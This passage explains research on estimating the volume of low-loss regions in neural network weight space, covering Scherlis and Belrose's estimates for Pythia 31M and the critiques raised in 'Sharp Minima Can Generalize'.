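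Averaging rⁿ over a sample of directions can greatly underestimate volume when n is large. Consider an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions with radius 1 along half its axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume is 100⁵⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times that of the unit ball. But in almost every random direction, the distance to the edge is only about √2, because the short axes limit it. A typical sample therefore gives a ratio of about 10¹⁵⁰, which is 850 orders of magnitude too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flat directions more often, using the averages of squared gradients that Adam already stores. Their estimates are much larger but, with high probability, still too low by an unknown amount.

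Some directions never affect the predictions on the test data, which makes the ordinary volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by its probability under the distribution of initial weights. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate that a random draw from this distribution lands in the region with probability

1 in 10^360,000,000.

That is roughly a factor of 10¹² for each parameter.

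Comparisons between networks are more informative than the absolute numbers. The estimated volume fell during training, as expected if a trained network needs more precise parameters. Scherlis and Belrose also trained an image classifier to fit its training data but do badly on a separate set of images. Its final region was smaller than that of a normally trained classifier. This fits the volume hypothesis, but the experiment compared two training objectives and didn't test how often training reaches each region.

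*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) lists further problems. A random direction may follow a long flat axis, which makes a small region look large. Rescaling the layers without changing the network's function can change the volume, just as it can change sharpness. For example, doubling the 784 incoming weights of a ReLU unit and halving its ten outgoing weights multiplies ordinary volumes by 2⁷⁷⁴, or about 10²³³. The paper still considers local volume useful, partly because the full region may be infinite and the test loss can vary across it.

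The probability that training ends in the low-loss region depends on how many starting points lead there, which even an exact measurement of the region's volume would not determine. Scherlis and Belrose suggest estimating that set of starting points directly, possibly with the training Jacobian, which describes how a full training run expands or shrinks small volumes.
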